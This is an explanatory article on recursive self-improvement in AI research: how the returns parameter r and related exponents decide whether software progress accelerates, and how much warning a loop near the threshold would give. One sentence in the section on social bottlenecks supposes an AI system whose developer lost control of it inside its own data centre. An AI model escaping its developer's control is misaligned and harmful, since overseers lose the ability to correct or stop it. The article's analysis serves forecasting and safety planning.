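# Warning time when returns to AI research are close to the threshold for self-sustaining growth

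## The returns parameter and the threshold at one

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that research staff delegate core parts of their work to teams of AI systems. If better systems do better research, which in turn produces better systems, progress could keep speeding up even without more chips or staff. It could also speed up once and then fade.

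Whether the loop accelerates or slows depends largely on what economists call the returns to research effort, written r. Roughly, r is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research put into it doubles. The loop keeps accelerating if r is above one and slows if r is below one. If r is close to one, the pace would change so gradually that it might look like the fast but fairly steady progress of recent years, and people disagree about whether there would be a great deal of warning or almost none.

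### How the loop speeds up or fades

AI systems improve when developers use more compute (the chips that train and run the systems) or find better software (algorithms, training methods, data and code). If engineers find a way to run a model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If those copies do AI research, the research workforce doubles and finds the next improvement sooner. Better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, whereas developers can use a better model for research almost at once. Most analysts therefore hold compute fixed and ask how far the acceleration could go through software improvements alone.

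However, researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the two effects with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems, which together write two papers a month. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the second needs six papers and takes three months, the third takes four and a half months, and progress fades. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many, the second needs three papers and takes a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinite progress eight months after the start. The threshold is where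 the number of papers needed doubles each time. The number of systems then grows as fast as the difficulty, and every doubling takes two months.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass all human intellectual activities could also design better machines, so that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In the fading version of the toy model, every system designs a better successor, yet progress slows, so an explosion does not necessarily follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that full automation of AI research does not guarantee acceleration if ideas get harder to find or if some input that AI cannot supply holds the work back. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had already recast the issue as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment"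 and proposed that each side write down its return curve so that historical evidence could refute it, and economists already had a suitable curve.

### Jones's equation with AI as the researcher

The economist Charles Jones proposed the curve in 1995 to describe how an economy's stock of ideas grows. Applied to AI software, it reads:

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the useful work done per unit of compute, and Ȧ is the increase in A per unit of time. R is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

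The two exponents carry the argument. The first, λ, reflects the loss from researchers duplicating one another. With λ at 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress; with λ at 0.6 they make only about one and a half times as much, because some of them chase the same idea or wait for each other. The second exponent, β, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the pace that a given workforce can sustain by 2^β. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls these the stepping-on-toes effect and the fishing-out effect. (Duplication alone can only push λ below one, and Ord caps it there. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues use put it at 1.40, so their λ has to reflect something besides duplication, whether real gains from scale or flaws in the data on research labour.)

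Dividing both sides by A gives the pace, the proportional growth rate of software:

Ȧ/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays put while A rises, so the pace falls. In Jones's account a growing population of researchers keeps ideas coming. Automation offers another way out. Once AI systems do all the research, the labour available is the compute that runs them multiplied by their efficiency, R = C × A. Substituting this gives:

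Ȧ/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

When C is fixed, everything in front of A is constant, so the pace varies as A^(λ−β). The power λ − β is the acceleration exponent, ε. A one per cent gain in software changes the pace by ε per cent, and a doubling of software multiplies it by 2^ε. The exponent is positive when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when the ratio r = λ/β exceeds one, so the threshold is r = 1.

If a growing workforce keeps software improving at a constant pace, R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, so software doubles λ/β times each time research input doubles.

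With λ set to 1 for simplicity and r at 1.25, doubling cumulative research input improves software by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. Because the chips have not changed, the AI workforce grows by the same factor. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the workforce is 2.4 times as large, so that doubling takes about 84 per cent as long. With r at 0.8, software and workforce grow by a factor of only 1.7, and the next doubling takes 15 per cent longer. With r at exactly 1, the workforce also doubles, so each doubling takes the same time.

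A loop is supercritical when r is above one and subcritical when r is below one. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a rising pace of progress with no growth in outside inputs such as compute or human researchers. It requires a supercritical loop. If r stayed above one indefinitely, the equation implies that A would reach infinity in a finite time, which hardly anyone takes literally. Chan and colleagues point out that physical and computational limits must eventually push r below one, and Ord adds that infinite growth would require the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero.

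Software progress can still be fast when r is below one. In a case Forethought works through, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. By Forethought's rough comparison, this is similar to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems in 2025 from all sources, including better chips and bigger budgets, though the software gains would start from a much higher level.

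### Where the simple model is weakest

Everything above assumes that R = C × A. If A measures the cost of running a model, this follows almost directly, because halving the cost doubles the number of copies that can be run. If A measures the cost of training a model, gains produce more capable systems rather than more copies, and Chan and colleagues concede that it is "potentially questionable" to assume that research labour then rises in proportion.

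Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that the model treats thinking as the only input to progress, although researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If better software does not greatly reduce the compute these tests need, the model overstates the case for acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives labour only a share α of the research input, with a fixed stock of experimental compute supplying the rest. The returns parameter then becomes αλ/β. If α is three quarters, a loop with λ/β of 1.2 has a returns parameter of 0.9, so the choice of what to count as a research input can move a loop near one across the threshold.

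Feedback loops outside software push the opposite way. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds to the software loop both research in other sectors and the extra output that funds more research. In its model, whether growth becomes explosive depends on the combined strength of all these loops, so it can happen even where software alone would fall short. Such growth would not count as self-sustaining acceleration in the narrow sense, because compute grows too, but a regulator might not care much about the difference.

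### One threshold, several notations

Authors write the condition in different ways, and two of them use the letter r for different things. Ord's r is the total exponent on A in the equation for Ȧ, which is 1 + λ − β. Cunningham and colleagues add up every route by which software affects its own rate of improvement and call the sum the total elasticity. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. The fully automated Jones model has two routes, the direct one (1 − β) and the one through AI labour (λ), so the total elasticity equals Ord's r. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology and defines it as the research gain that an improvement passes on to successor systems, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In Jones's terms, this is λ/β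 again. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works directly with ε.

The last two columns of the table apply each measure to two invented loops. Loop X has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Loop Y has λ = 1.2 and β = 1.

| Source | Quantity | In Jones's terms | Threshold | Loop X | Loop Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, Epoch AI, Chan and colleagues | returns parameter, r | λ/β | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
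| Burtsev | reproduction number | λ/β | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ord | exponent, also written r | 1 + λ − β | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | total elasticity | 1 + λ − β | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Li and colleagues | acceleration exponent, ε | λ − β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All of these put a loop on the same side of the threshold, but they give different distances from it. Suppose X and Y have the same returns parameter r, above the threshold. After ten doublings of software, roughly a thousandfold gain, the pace has doubled in X and quadrupled in Y. Because ε = β(r − 1), the same r means slower acceleration when β is smaller. Estimating how soon an acceleration would show up therefore requires ε, which can't be calculated from r alone.

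The exponent also gives a way to define closeness to the threshold. Returns are near-critical, as the term is used here, if the pace of software progress would change by less than a factor of two before software reaches its effective limits, the point beyond which nobody can improve it much on given hardware. Forethought guesses that software could improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) after AI takes over the research, which is about 20 to 53 doublings. For the pace to change less than twofold, ε would have to be within 0.05 of zero over 20 doublings, or within 0.02 over 53. With β around one, r would then have to be within 5 per cent of one in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. Both ranges are far narrower than the uncertainty in any existing estimate of r.

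### What counts as a warning

Warning time is the interval between the first sign that would justify action and the moment when action comes too late. Identifying either point takes judgement, and the second depends on who has to act. A company can halt a project in days, but Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Eighteen months might therefore be ample time to halt a project but far too short to establish those safeguards.

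A rising pace of progress is, by itself, poor evidence that r has reached one. More chips or more staff will raise the pace. Handing research over to AI also produces a jump (the initial speed-up), even if r is well below one and the gain later fades. AI may also be very good at one part of the work and lift overall progress until that part can't be improved further. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and their example is a piece of low-level code that already runs at half its possible efficiency, so its efficiency can only double. A growth spurt is a real acceleration while it lasts, and nobody can tell from the curve that it will end.

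Experts also do not agree in advance on what would change their minds. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants who expected rapid progress and participants who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary findings. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau saw a limit on the models' general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress blamed clumsy tools that would soon be fixed. When AI took over more research tasks, those expecting rapid progress saw the start of compounding, while those expecting a plateau thought the easy tasks were going first and progress would stall on the harder ones. Much of the relevant evidence is also held inside companies, which often use new models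 for their own research before releasing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a similar spread of opinion. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 per cent that the next few years would compress six years of progress into two, and generalist forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent.

Views differ on how much warning there would be if r were close to one. Some expect a long warning, since each doubling of software would take only slightly less time than the one before, and years could pass before the pace became unmanageable. Others agree that it could take years but doubt that anyone could use the time, because, as Burtsev argues, a loop that had only just crossed the threshold would be hard to tell from ordinary acceleration. Still others expect little time whatever r is, because handing AI research to machines would multiply the pace of software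 progress, by eight in Forethought's median estimate, before any further feedback began.

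## The case for a long warning: acceleration builds slowly just above the threshold

In the standard model, the run-up to an explosion can be quick, but its speed depends on the acceleration exponent ε, which is small when returns are only a little above one. The pace of progress would then take years or even decades to double, and a government or company that tracked it would have most of that time to act.

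Nobody appears to have published the argument in quite this form. It is a reconstruction that combines algebra from growth models with a claim from an older debate about AI takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it) that gradual change allows time to prepare. Neither side in that debate argued from a returns parameter near one.

### How long the pace takes to double

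With compute fixed, the pace varies as A^ε. If software is measured so that A = 1 today, and g0 is today's pace, then:

Ȧ/A = g0 A^ε

Collecting the terms in A on one side and integrating gives A^(−ε) = 1 − εg0t, where t is time in years. The pace is g0 times A^ε, so:

g(t) = g0 / (1 − εg0t)

This is easier to read upside down. The reciprocal of the pace, 1/g, falls in a straight line, and the time software needs to double is proportional to 1/g. Above the threshold, then, each passing year takes the same number of days off the doubling time. When no days are left the pace is infinite, which happens at:

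t* = 1/(εg0)

As ε falls towards zero, t* moves arbitrarily far into the future. Software would reach its effective limits before t*, so t* is useful only as a measure of how fast a loop is speeding up.

An essay on the LessWrong forum, *hyperbolic takeoff*, derives the same solution for the output of AI systems as a share of the world economy. It takes an exponent of 0.5 from David Roodman's fit to the long history of world output, and it assumes that all world output goes into improving AI from the day AI can replace human effort. The formula gives infinite output eight months after that day. With an exponent of 0.05 and the same assumptions otherwise, it gives nearly seven years.

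The pace has doubled when A^ε = 2, which takes 1/ε doublings of software and happens exactly halfway to t*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, states the same result in terms of research: each additional one per cent of cumulative research, net of duplication, changes the pace by (r − 1) per cent. The stock of research therefore has to double twenty times to double the pace at r = 1.05, but only once at r = 2.

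The following table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes λ = 0.5, fixed compute and staff, no limits to software, and software that initially triples each year, or doubles every 230 days. That pace is a little faster than one long record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

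| r | ε | Software doublings before the pace changes twofold | Years that takes | Yearly change in the doubling time | Years to a millionfold gain in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.056 | 18 (pace halves) | 16 | 14 days longer | 19 |
| 1 | 0 | never | never | none | 12.6 |
| 1.05 | 0.024 | 42 (pace doubles) | 19 | 6 days shorter | 10.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.083 | 12 (pace doubles) | 5.5 | 21 days shorter | 7.5 |
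| 2 | 0.25 | 4 (pace doubles) | 1.8 | 63 days shorter | 3.5 |

When r is 1.05, the loop is supercritical and in theory leads to infinite progress. For the first decade, though, its doubling time of seven and a half months shortens by only about six days a year. When r is 0.9, the loop is fading and the doubling time lengthens by two weeks a year. Over a five-year planning period, the two cases differ far less than the word "threshold" suggests.

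### Why r alone does not fix the speed

The exponent equals λ(1 − 1/r), so at the same r a lower λ means a slower acceleration. Forethought puts λ, after allowing for the compute that experiments need, somewhere between 0.15 and 0.6, with a median of 0.3. At r = 1.2, software must double 40 times before the pace doubles if λ is 0.15, and 10 times if λ is 0.6. If software starts out tripling yearly, that takes about 18 years in the first case and four and a half in the second. So someone who knew r exactly could still be wrong about the speed by a factor of four. In Forethought's worked case, with r at 2.5 and λ at 0.3, the pace doubles after between five and six doublings of software, which Forethought offers as a very rough median for a loop that does accelerate.

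Retraining slows acceleration further, though hardly at all near the threshold. Developers have to train each new generation of AI, and as progress speeds up, the training runs have to get shorter. Forethought assumes that each time the pace doubles, developers use one extra doubling of software to halve the length of training. A loop that needed 4 software doublings to double the pace now needs 5, a quarter more, while a loop near the threshold that needed 42 now needs 43.

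The choice of unit is a more awkward problem. The loop runs on research labour, so A should measure how much research labour a given stock of chips supplies. Forethought argues that software by this measure doubles about every three months, while training efficiency (how little compute it takes to train a system of a given ability) doubles every six, because better training also yields more capable researchers. If so, a tripling per year is too slow a starting rate. With a three-month doubling time, the 19 years at r = 1.05 fall to about seven and a half, the five and a half years at r = 1.2 to a little over two, and the 1.8 years at r = 2 to about nine months. Any initial speed-up would shorten all three further by the same factor. The number of doublings would not change, so it is the safer figure to use.

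### Loops that never double their pace

Because software has limits, some supercritical loops run out of room before the pace has doubled at all. If N doublings remain, the pace never doubles when 1/ε is greater than N, which works out as:

r < λN / (λN − 1)

With λ at 0.5, the upper edge of the near-critical band is 1.11 if 20 doublings remain and 1.04 if 53 remain, the two ends of Forethought's range. A loop with returns between 1 and that edge is near-critical even though it is strictly self-sustaining. At the upper edge with 20 doublings left, software reaches its limits in about nine years, by which time the pace has only just doubled. At a constant pace, it would take twelve and a half years.

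The width of the band depends on the same uncertainties as before. With Forethought's median λ of 0.3 in place of 0.5, the band's upper edge lies between 1.07 and 1.20. Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2, so its central case is at the edge of the band if the limits are as near as it thinks they could be. The band is narrower if software is measured as research labour. Each doubling of training efficiency then counts as about two doublings of software, so 40 to 106 doublings remain, and at λ = 0.5 the upper edge lies between 1.02 and 1.05.

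The argument for a long warning also holds if r is somewhat above this narrow band, because the pace then doubles so late that the practical result is much the same as inside the band, where it never doubles.

### From a slow start to time for preparation

The solution also relates the time remaining to the time already gone, which matters more for warning than the doubling time does. When the pace has risen by a factor k, the time remaining until t* is 1/(k − 1) times the time already gone. So if the pace takes two years to rise by 10 per cent, another twenty years remain. If ε stays constant, acceleration that starts slowly also stays slow through the middle of the period, but this gives a long warning only if somebody measures the pace well enough to notice a change of 10 per cent.

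Warning time can be calculated from this once two points are chosen. Suppose, arbitrarily, that a rise of a quarter in the pace is the first sign that would move anyone to act, and that institutions can no longer keep up once the pace has quadrupled. The interval between these points is 55 per cent of t*, which on the table's assumptions is two years at r = 2, six years at r = 1.2 and 21 years at r = 1.05. (At r = 1.05 the pace would quadruple only after 84 doublings of software. Forethought's range for the limits is well short of that, so the pace would never quadruple.) Two years might well be too few to set up new legal and institutional safeguards, while six would allow a serious attempt. Choosing other points would change the 55 per cent, but for any fixed pair the warning is proportional to 1/ε, so it grows without limit as r falls towards one.

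The claim that gradual change gives people time to prepare is older than any of these calculations. Its best-known source is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano predicts a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, so the four-year doubling would be a visible middle stage between today's economy and a runaway one. Christiano argues partly from common sense, since whoever can build something impressive now could probably have built a slightly worse but still impressive version a little earlier. He also argues from history, since British output rose along a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution.

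According to the blog, people in a gradual takeoff would see that a transformation was under way before it became dangerous, and "there will be time to prepare". Researchers could test how AI systems slightly below human level behave, and governments would have a chance to get involved. In a sudden takeoff, all the safety work would have to be ready beforehand, without any trial and error. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly argues that a slow, continuous takeoff might be the safest route even if it started soon.

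None of this involves r, but Christiano's prediction can be tested with the same kind of equation. Suppose world output grows with a constant exponent B, as software does with ε. A four-year doubling then ends 4/(2^B − 1) years before the blow-up, and the first one-year doubling begins 2^B/(2^B − 1) years before it. The prediction holds for any B up to 2, because the four-year doubling then ends before the one-year doubling begins. With Roodman's exponent of 0.5, the gap between them is about six years, and with an exponent of 0.05 it is 84 years.

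In a smooth model, then, Christiano's middle stage is almost guaranteed, and a sudden takeoff requires a break in the growth curve. In the abrupt version of *hyperbolic takeoff*, that break comes when AI that can replace human effort arrives all at once, and world output doubles within about 70 days. The essay also simulates a gradual version, in which AI takes over a growing share of the work and the economy crosses from diminishing returns into runaway growth. Some of these simulations met Christiano's condition and others did not. The transition typically became visible only a year or two ahead, with output growing by 30 to 70 per cent in the final year.

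That result is a useful check on the long-warning view. The essay kept its exponent near 0.5, about twenty times the table's value at r = 1.05, and smoothness alone added a year or two of warning. The decades of warning come from the small exponent. Gradualists have sometimes blurred this distinction, because "slow" in the takeoff debate means smooth. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes this usage, arguing that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

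Christiano's confidence in the middle stage seems to have weakened as well. Astral Codex Ten gives Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff as about a third. A later comment under the heading *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, raises an estimate of 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. Almost all of this probability now lies in worlds close to the dividing line, where a four-year doubling only just fails to come first. The comment gives abrupt jumps a probability of less than 10 per cent.

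### Slowness outside the loop

Other gradualists expect the delay to come from society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that society will transform only as fast as people and organisations change. Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients would feel a burst of progress in the laboratory much later and more gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

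If that is right, the warning is longer even for a loop well above the threshold, since any delay between better software and its effects adds to the time available. Kapoor and colleagues propose testing claims about recursive self-improvement "to get early warnings", though they do not argue from returns to research or promise that the warning will be long. Their evaluations, called CRUX, give AI agents long, messy tasks whose success is hard to check, including open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. More favourable reviews could come before any change in the overall pace of progress, because they would show AI starting to do the part of research that now holds the loop back.

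Tadepalli's model also implies that there would be early signs. In it, AI never takes over the last few research tasks, and whether progress accelerates depends on how fast the share of tasks AI can do grows and how fast the amount of research each unit of compute supplies on those tasks grows. Both rates can in principle be measured today, which could be years before the threshold is crossed. Many other models start from full automation of AI research, so they offer nothing to watch until automation is complete.

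Social bottlenecks such as regulation are better evidence that the benefits of AI will arrive slowly than that its dangers will. Yudkowsky argued in his debate with Christiano that regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, but that a catastrophe needs nobody's approval. The clinical trials that delay a new drug would not delay a cyberattack, or an AI system that its developer had lost control of inside its own data centre.

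### A steady pace can still cover a lot of ground

The last column of the table shows the main difficulty for the long-warning view. At r = 1 the pace never changes, and software still improves a millionfold in about twelve and a half years. Raising r to 1.05 shortens that by less than two years. Forethought cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute (chips and software combined) might allow a thousand times as many AI systems, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable.

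If it becomes too late to act once AI reaches some dangerous level of ability, a value of r near one does little to delay that point, because the time available depends mostly on today's pace of progress. An r near one does delay the stage at which progress becomes too fast for anyone to respond to, which is the danger people usually have in mind when they talk about an explosion.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's position with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Yudkowsky also argues for real jumps in ability, and the favourite example is human evolution. The steps from monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships. Christiano answers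 that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, so a small change could release a large unused ability, whereas AI developers constantly look for usefulness and would pick up such gains early.

The blog gives the chimpanzee analogy little weight because of that answer. But the answer does not apply to the IQ example, which has no jump. Growth in that example is threefold every year, so anyone watching only the growth rate would have seen no change.

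## The case that a long warning could not be read

On the assumptions of the long-warning case, a loop with r at 1.05 takes about three and a half years to raise its pace by 10 per cent, and many other things can change the pace by as much in that time. This is the main reason to doubt that anyone could read the warning. Burtsev gives the clearest formal basis for this doubt, in a model where each improvement in AI takes time to improve research.

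### One trip round the loop

Burtsev measures capability, x, by how much cheaper it has become to do a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.01 is a gain of about one per cent. Capability grows at the rate:

ẋ(t) = b(t) · f[x(t)] · e^Φ[x(t − τ)]

The first factor, b, is baseline research productivity, which depends on staff, chips and money. The second, f, falls as the easier ideas run out. The third is the boost that AI gives to research. It depends on capability a time τ earlier, because developers have to test an improvement, train it into a successor and deploy that successor before it helps with research. Burtsev takes half a year as a plausible value for this delay, called the generation time.

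Suppose a laboratory makes a one per cent gain in capability. If nothing got in the way, the gain would raise later research productivity by a per cent, where a is the recursive gain. Only a share χ of that survives the development pipeline, since some AI-written work fails evaluation, waits for a human reviewer or never reaches the next system. Meanwhile the gain has used up some of the easier ideas, which lowers the productivity of further work by σ per cent, the hardening of the research frontier. The reproduction number is the ratio of the two:

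R_AI = χa/σ

With a at 0.8, χ at 0.75 and σ at 0.5 (invented values), R_AI is 1.2 and gains grow from one generation to the next. If a backlog of reviews lowered χ to 0.6, R_AI would be 0.96 and gains would shrink, even though the AI systems were no worse. χ also does not measure how independently AI works. It can be high when humans stay closely involved, if they check and adopt AI's contributions efficiently, and it is low for a fully autonomous system whose output keeps failing its tests.

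### How fast a gain grows near the threshold

Call the small extra gain ξ and the current speed of progress v. Hardening wears the gain away at the rate vσ, and feedback adds to it in proportion to its size one generation earlier:

ξ̇(t) = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

A gain that grows or shrinks at a steady rate μ satisfies μ + vσ = vχa e^(−μτ). At R_AI = 1 the solution is μ = 0, and close to that point it is approximately:

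μ ≈ vσ(R_AI − 1) / (1 + vσ R_AI τ)

The numerator is how much feedback exceeds hardening, and the denominator is the drag from the delay. As R_AI rises through one, μ passes smoothly through zero, so nothing jumps at the threshold. If outside inputs stay constant, the pace of the whole loop also grows at the rate μ.

If software triples each year and χa is 0.5, a gain at R_AI = 1.1 grows by about 4 per cent a year and takes nearly 18 years to double. At R_AI = 1.5, it grows by about 16 per cent a year and doubles in just under five years.

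Faster research raises the growth rate μ, but only up to a ceiling of ln R_AI/τ, because each trip round the loop multiplies the gain by R_AI and a half-year delay τ allows at most two trips a year. For R_AI = 1.1 the ceiling is 0.19 a year, or 21 per cent annual growth, and the gain doubles in 3.6 years. For R_AI = 1.5 it is 0.81 a year, and the gain doubles in about ten months. Both ceilings are roughly five times the rates at today's pace, so a loop just above the threshold could grow much faster if something else, such as money, sped up research.

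### Why speed says little about the threshold

The speed v multiplies both hardening and feedback, so it cancels out of R_AI. Extra chips or staff can therefore speed up progress without bringing the loop closer to sustaining itself. Burtsev notes that compute can still matter indirectly if it shortens the development cycle or lets more of the gains through. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold amplifies its gains too slowly to stand out. Burtsev therefore calls rapid progress neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of having crossed it.

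A loop below the threshold can accelerate faster than one above it, so growth curves can rank loops in the wrong order. With λ at 0.5 and software initially tripling, a loop with a reproduction number of 0.8, well below the threshold, speeds up by about a fifth in the first year if its outside research inputs double every year. A loop at 1.1 with constant inputs speeds up by about 5 per cent, or less with a delay. In one of Burtsev's simulations, feedback that never reaches the threshold still brings human-level AI forward by 2.7 years.

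A company that measured its own feedback loop correctly could still misjudge whether growth was self-sustaining, because laboratories learn from each other. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own work, and each gain at one also produces a gain 0.4 times as large at the other. Either laboratory alone is well below the threshold of 1, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev proves the general result for any number of laboratories or countries, so detecting the threshold might require data from all of them.

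Burtsev leaves open the possibility that the threshold could be detected. Researchers might see the reproduction number change before the most visible phase of acceleration if they could measure the recursive gain, the share that survives and the hardening over successive generations of AI. But no existing evidence separates the three, and the simulations use assumed values. For now, anyone trying to detect the threshold has to rely mainly on the curve.

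### How long noise would hide the curve

How hard would the curve be to read? The following calculation is an illustration, and it keeps the assumptions of the long-warning case, including constant compute and staff. An analyst takes a reading of software efficiency every quarter. Each reading has a standard error of 0.3 on a natural-log scale, so it is typically off by about a third in one direction or a quarter in the other. The analyst then fits a parabola:

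ln A = level + g0 t + c t²

Steady exponential growth gives c = 0. Above the threshold c is positive, starting at εg0²/2. After T years and n readings, the standard error of c is about 0.3 × √(180/n) / T². With four readings a year, this error falls in proportion to 1/T^2.5, so doubling the length of the record divides it by about 5.7. Suppose the analyst reports an acceleration once c is twice its standard error.

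| r | Yearly rise in the growth rate at the start | Years to detection, if the curvature stays at its starting value | Years to detection on the actual curve | Years to a millionfold gain | Years to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.029 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 38 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The third column gives the simpler calculation, which fails at r = 2, where it puts detection just after the blow-up. The actual curve steepens, so detection comes earlier in every row than that column shows.

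Detection takes longer as r approaches the threshold, as the sceptics would expect, but the time to blow-up grows much faster. Once the analyst is convinced, about 30 years remain at r = 1.05, a little over six at 1.2, and about one at 2. Noise alone therefore supports the long-warning view. There is much less warning if the deadline is a particular level of software rather than infinite speed. By the time the analyst notices an r of 1.05, software has already improved nearly 40,000-fold, and a millionfold gain is only about two years off. That gain is three years off at 1.2 and one year off at 2, so by this measure a loop slightly further above the threshold gives the most warning.

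These figures depend less on the assumptions than they might seem to. Doubling the error of each reading lengthens the wait by only about a third, and an analyst who already knew the starting level and pace exactly would need about half as long. Two standard errors is a lenient test, though, because the analyst has only an even chance of reaching it by the dates in the table. The calculation also assumes that each reading's error is independent of the last. If the same error affected several years of readings, taking more of them would not help.

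### Inputs that nobody recorded

Assuming constant research inputs helps the analyst more than anything else in the calculation. At r = 1.05 the growth rate of software rises by only 0.029 a year, from about 1.10 to 1.13 in the first year. If research inputs also grow by a little under 10 per cent a year without anyone recording it, then with λ at 0.5 the growth rate rises by a further 0.05 a year. The curvature of the parabola then reflects the sum of the two effects and looks like that of a loop with r at 1.15.

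The same drift can make a loop appear to be on the wrong side of the threshold. With r at 0.95, the growth rate falls by 0.032 a year, but the drift adds 0.05 and turns this into an apparent rise, so a fading loop looks like a self-sustaining one with r at about 1.03. With r at exactly one, the analyst would announce an acceleration within eight years, and every further reading would make the false result look more certain. If recorded inputs overstated the true ones by a similar amount, a loop at 1.05 would seem to be slowing down. A longer record reduces the effect of noise but not of drift, so drift makes the warning unreadable near the threshold. At r = 2, where the growth rate rises by 0.30 a year, the same drift would hardly matter.

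Cunningham and colleagues show that dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort gives the returns to research only while software grows at a steady rate. When growth is accelerating, which is when people would need the estimate, software has not yet caught up with the extra effort and the ratio is too low. For example, if λ and β are both 0.5, research effort triples each year and software's growth rate rises by 10 per cent a year, the ratio is 0.82 when true returns are one. An estimate slightly below one, taken during an acceleration, might therefore be consistent with returns above one.

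### Look-alikes below the threshold

Several ordinary developments, all under way, could produce this kind of drift. The most obvious is growth in staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. To detect an r of 1.05 amid this growth, an analyst would have to know the yearly growth of total research input to within about 5 per cent, roughly the difference between 3.3-fold and 3.5-fold. The range for staff growth alone is far wider than that.

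A company can also move compute from one use to another. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The figure is hard to use because a tiny share might grow 100-fold and still be small, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. An outsider would see research speed up without knowing how much of the extra effort came from better AI and how much from moving more chips to run it.

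AI's rising share of research tasks is another source, and it needs no growth in total resources. Suppose research consists of tasks done one after another, and the tasks AI takes over no longer take any time. Research then runs twice as fast when AI does half the work, and two and a half times as fast when it does 60 per cent. Starting from half, a rise of about two percentage points a year in AI's share is enough to add the 0.05 in the example. Like a growth spurt, the rise would end, in this case once AI had taken over every task it could do, but until then it would look much like feedback.

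A change in how software efficiency is measured can also look like a change in how fast it is growing. Analysts usually infer software efficiency from the part of AI improvement that extra training compute does not explain, so their estimates depend on which abilities they test and at what scale. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list include a threefold yearly gain for basic training, 3.5-fold for the whole development process, and tenfold for the whole process in a more recent study. An analyst who joined the last two into one series would see the logarithmic growth rate nearly double. Another study they cite found gains of 1.5-fold a year on small training runs and 2.5-fold on the largest, so measured growth in a record that follows the largest systems could speed up simply because the systems are getting bigger.

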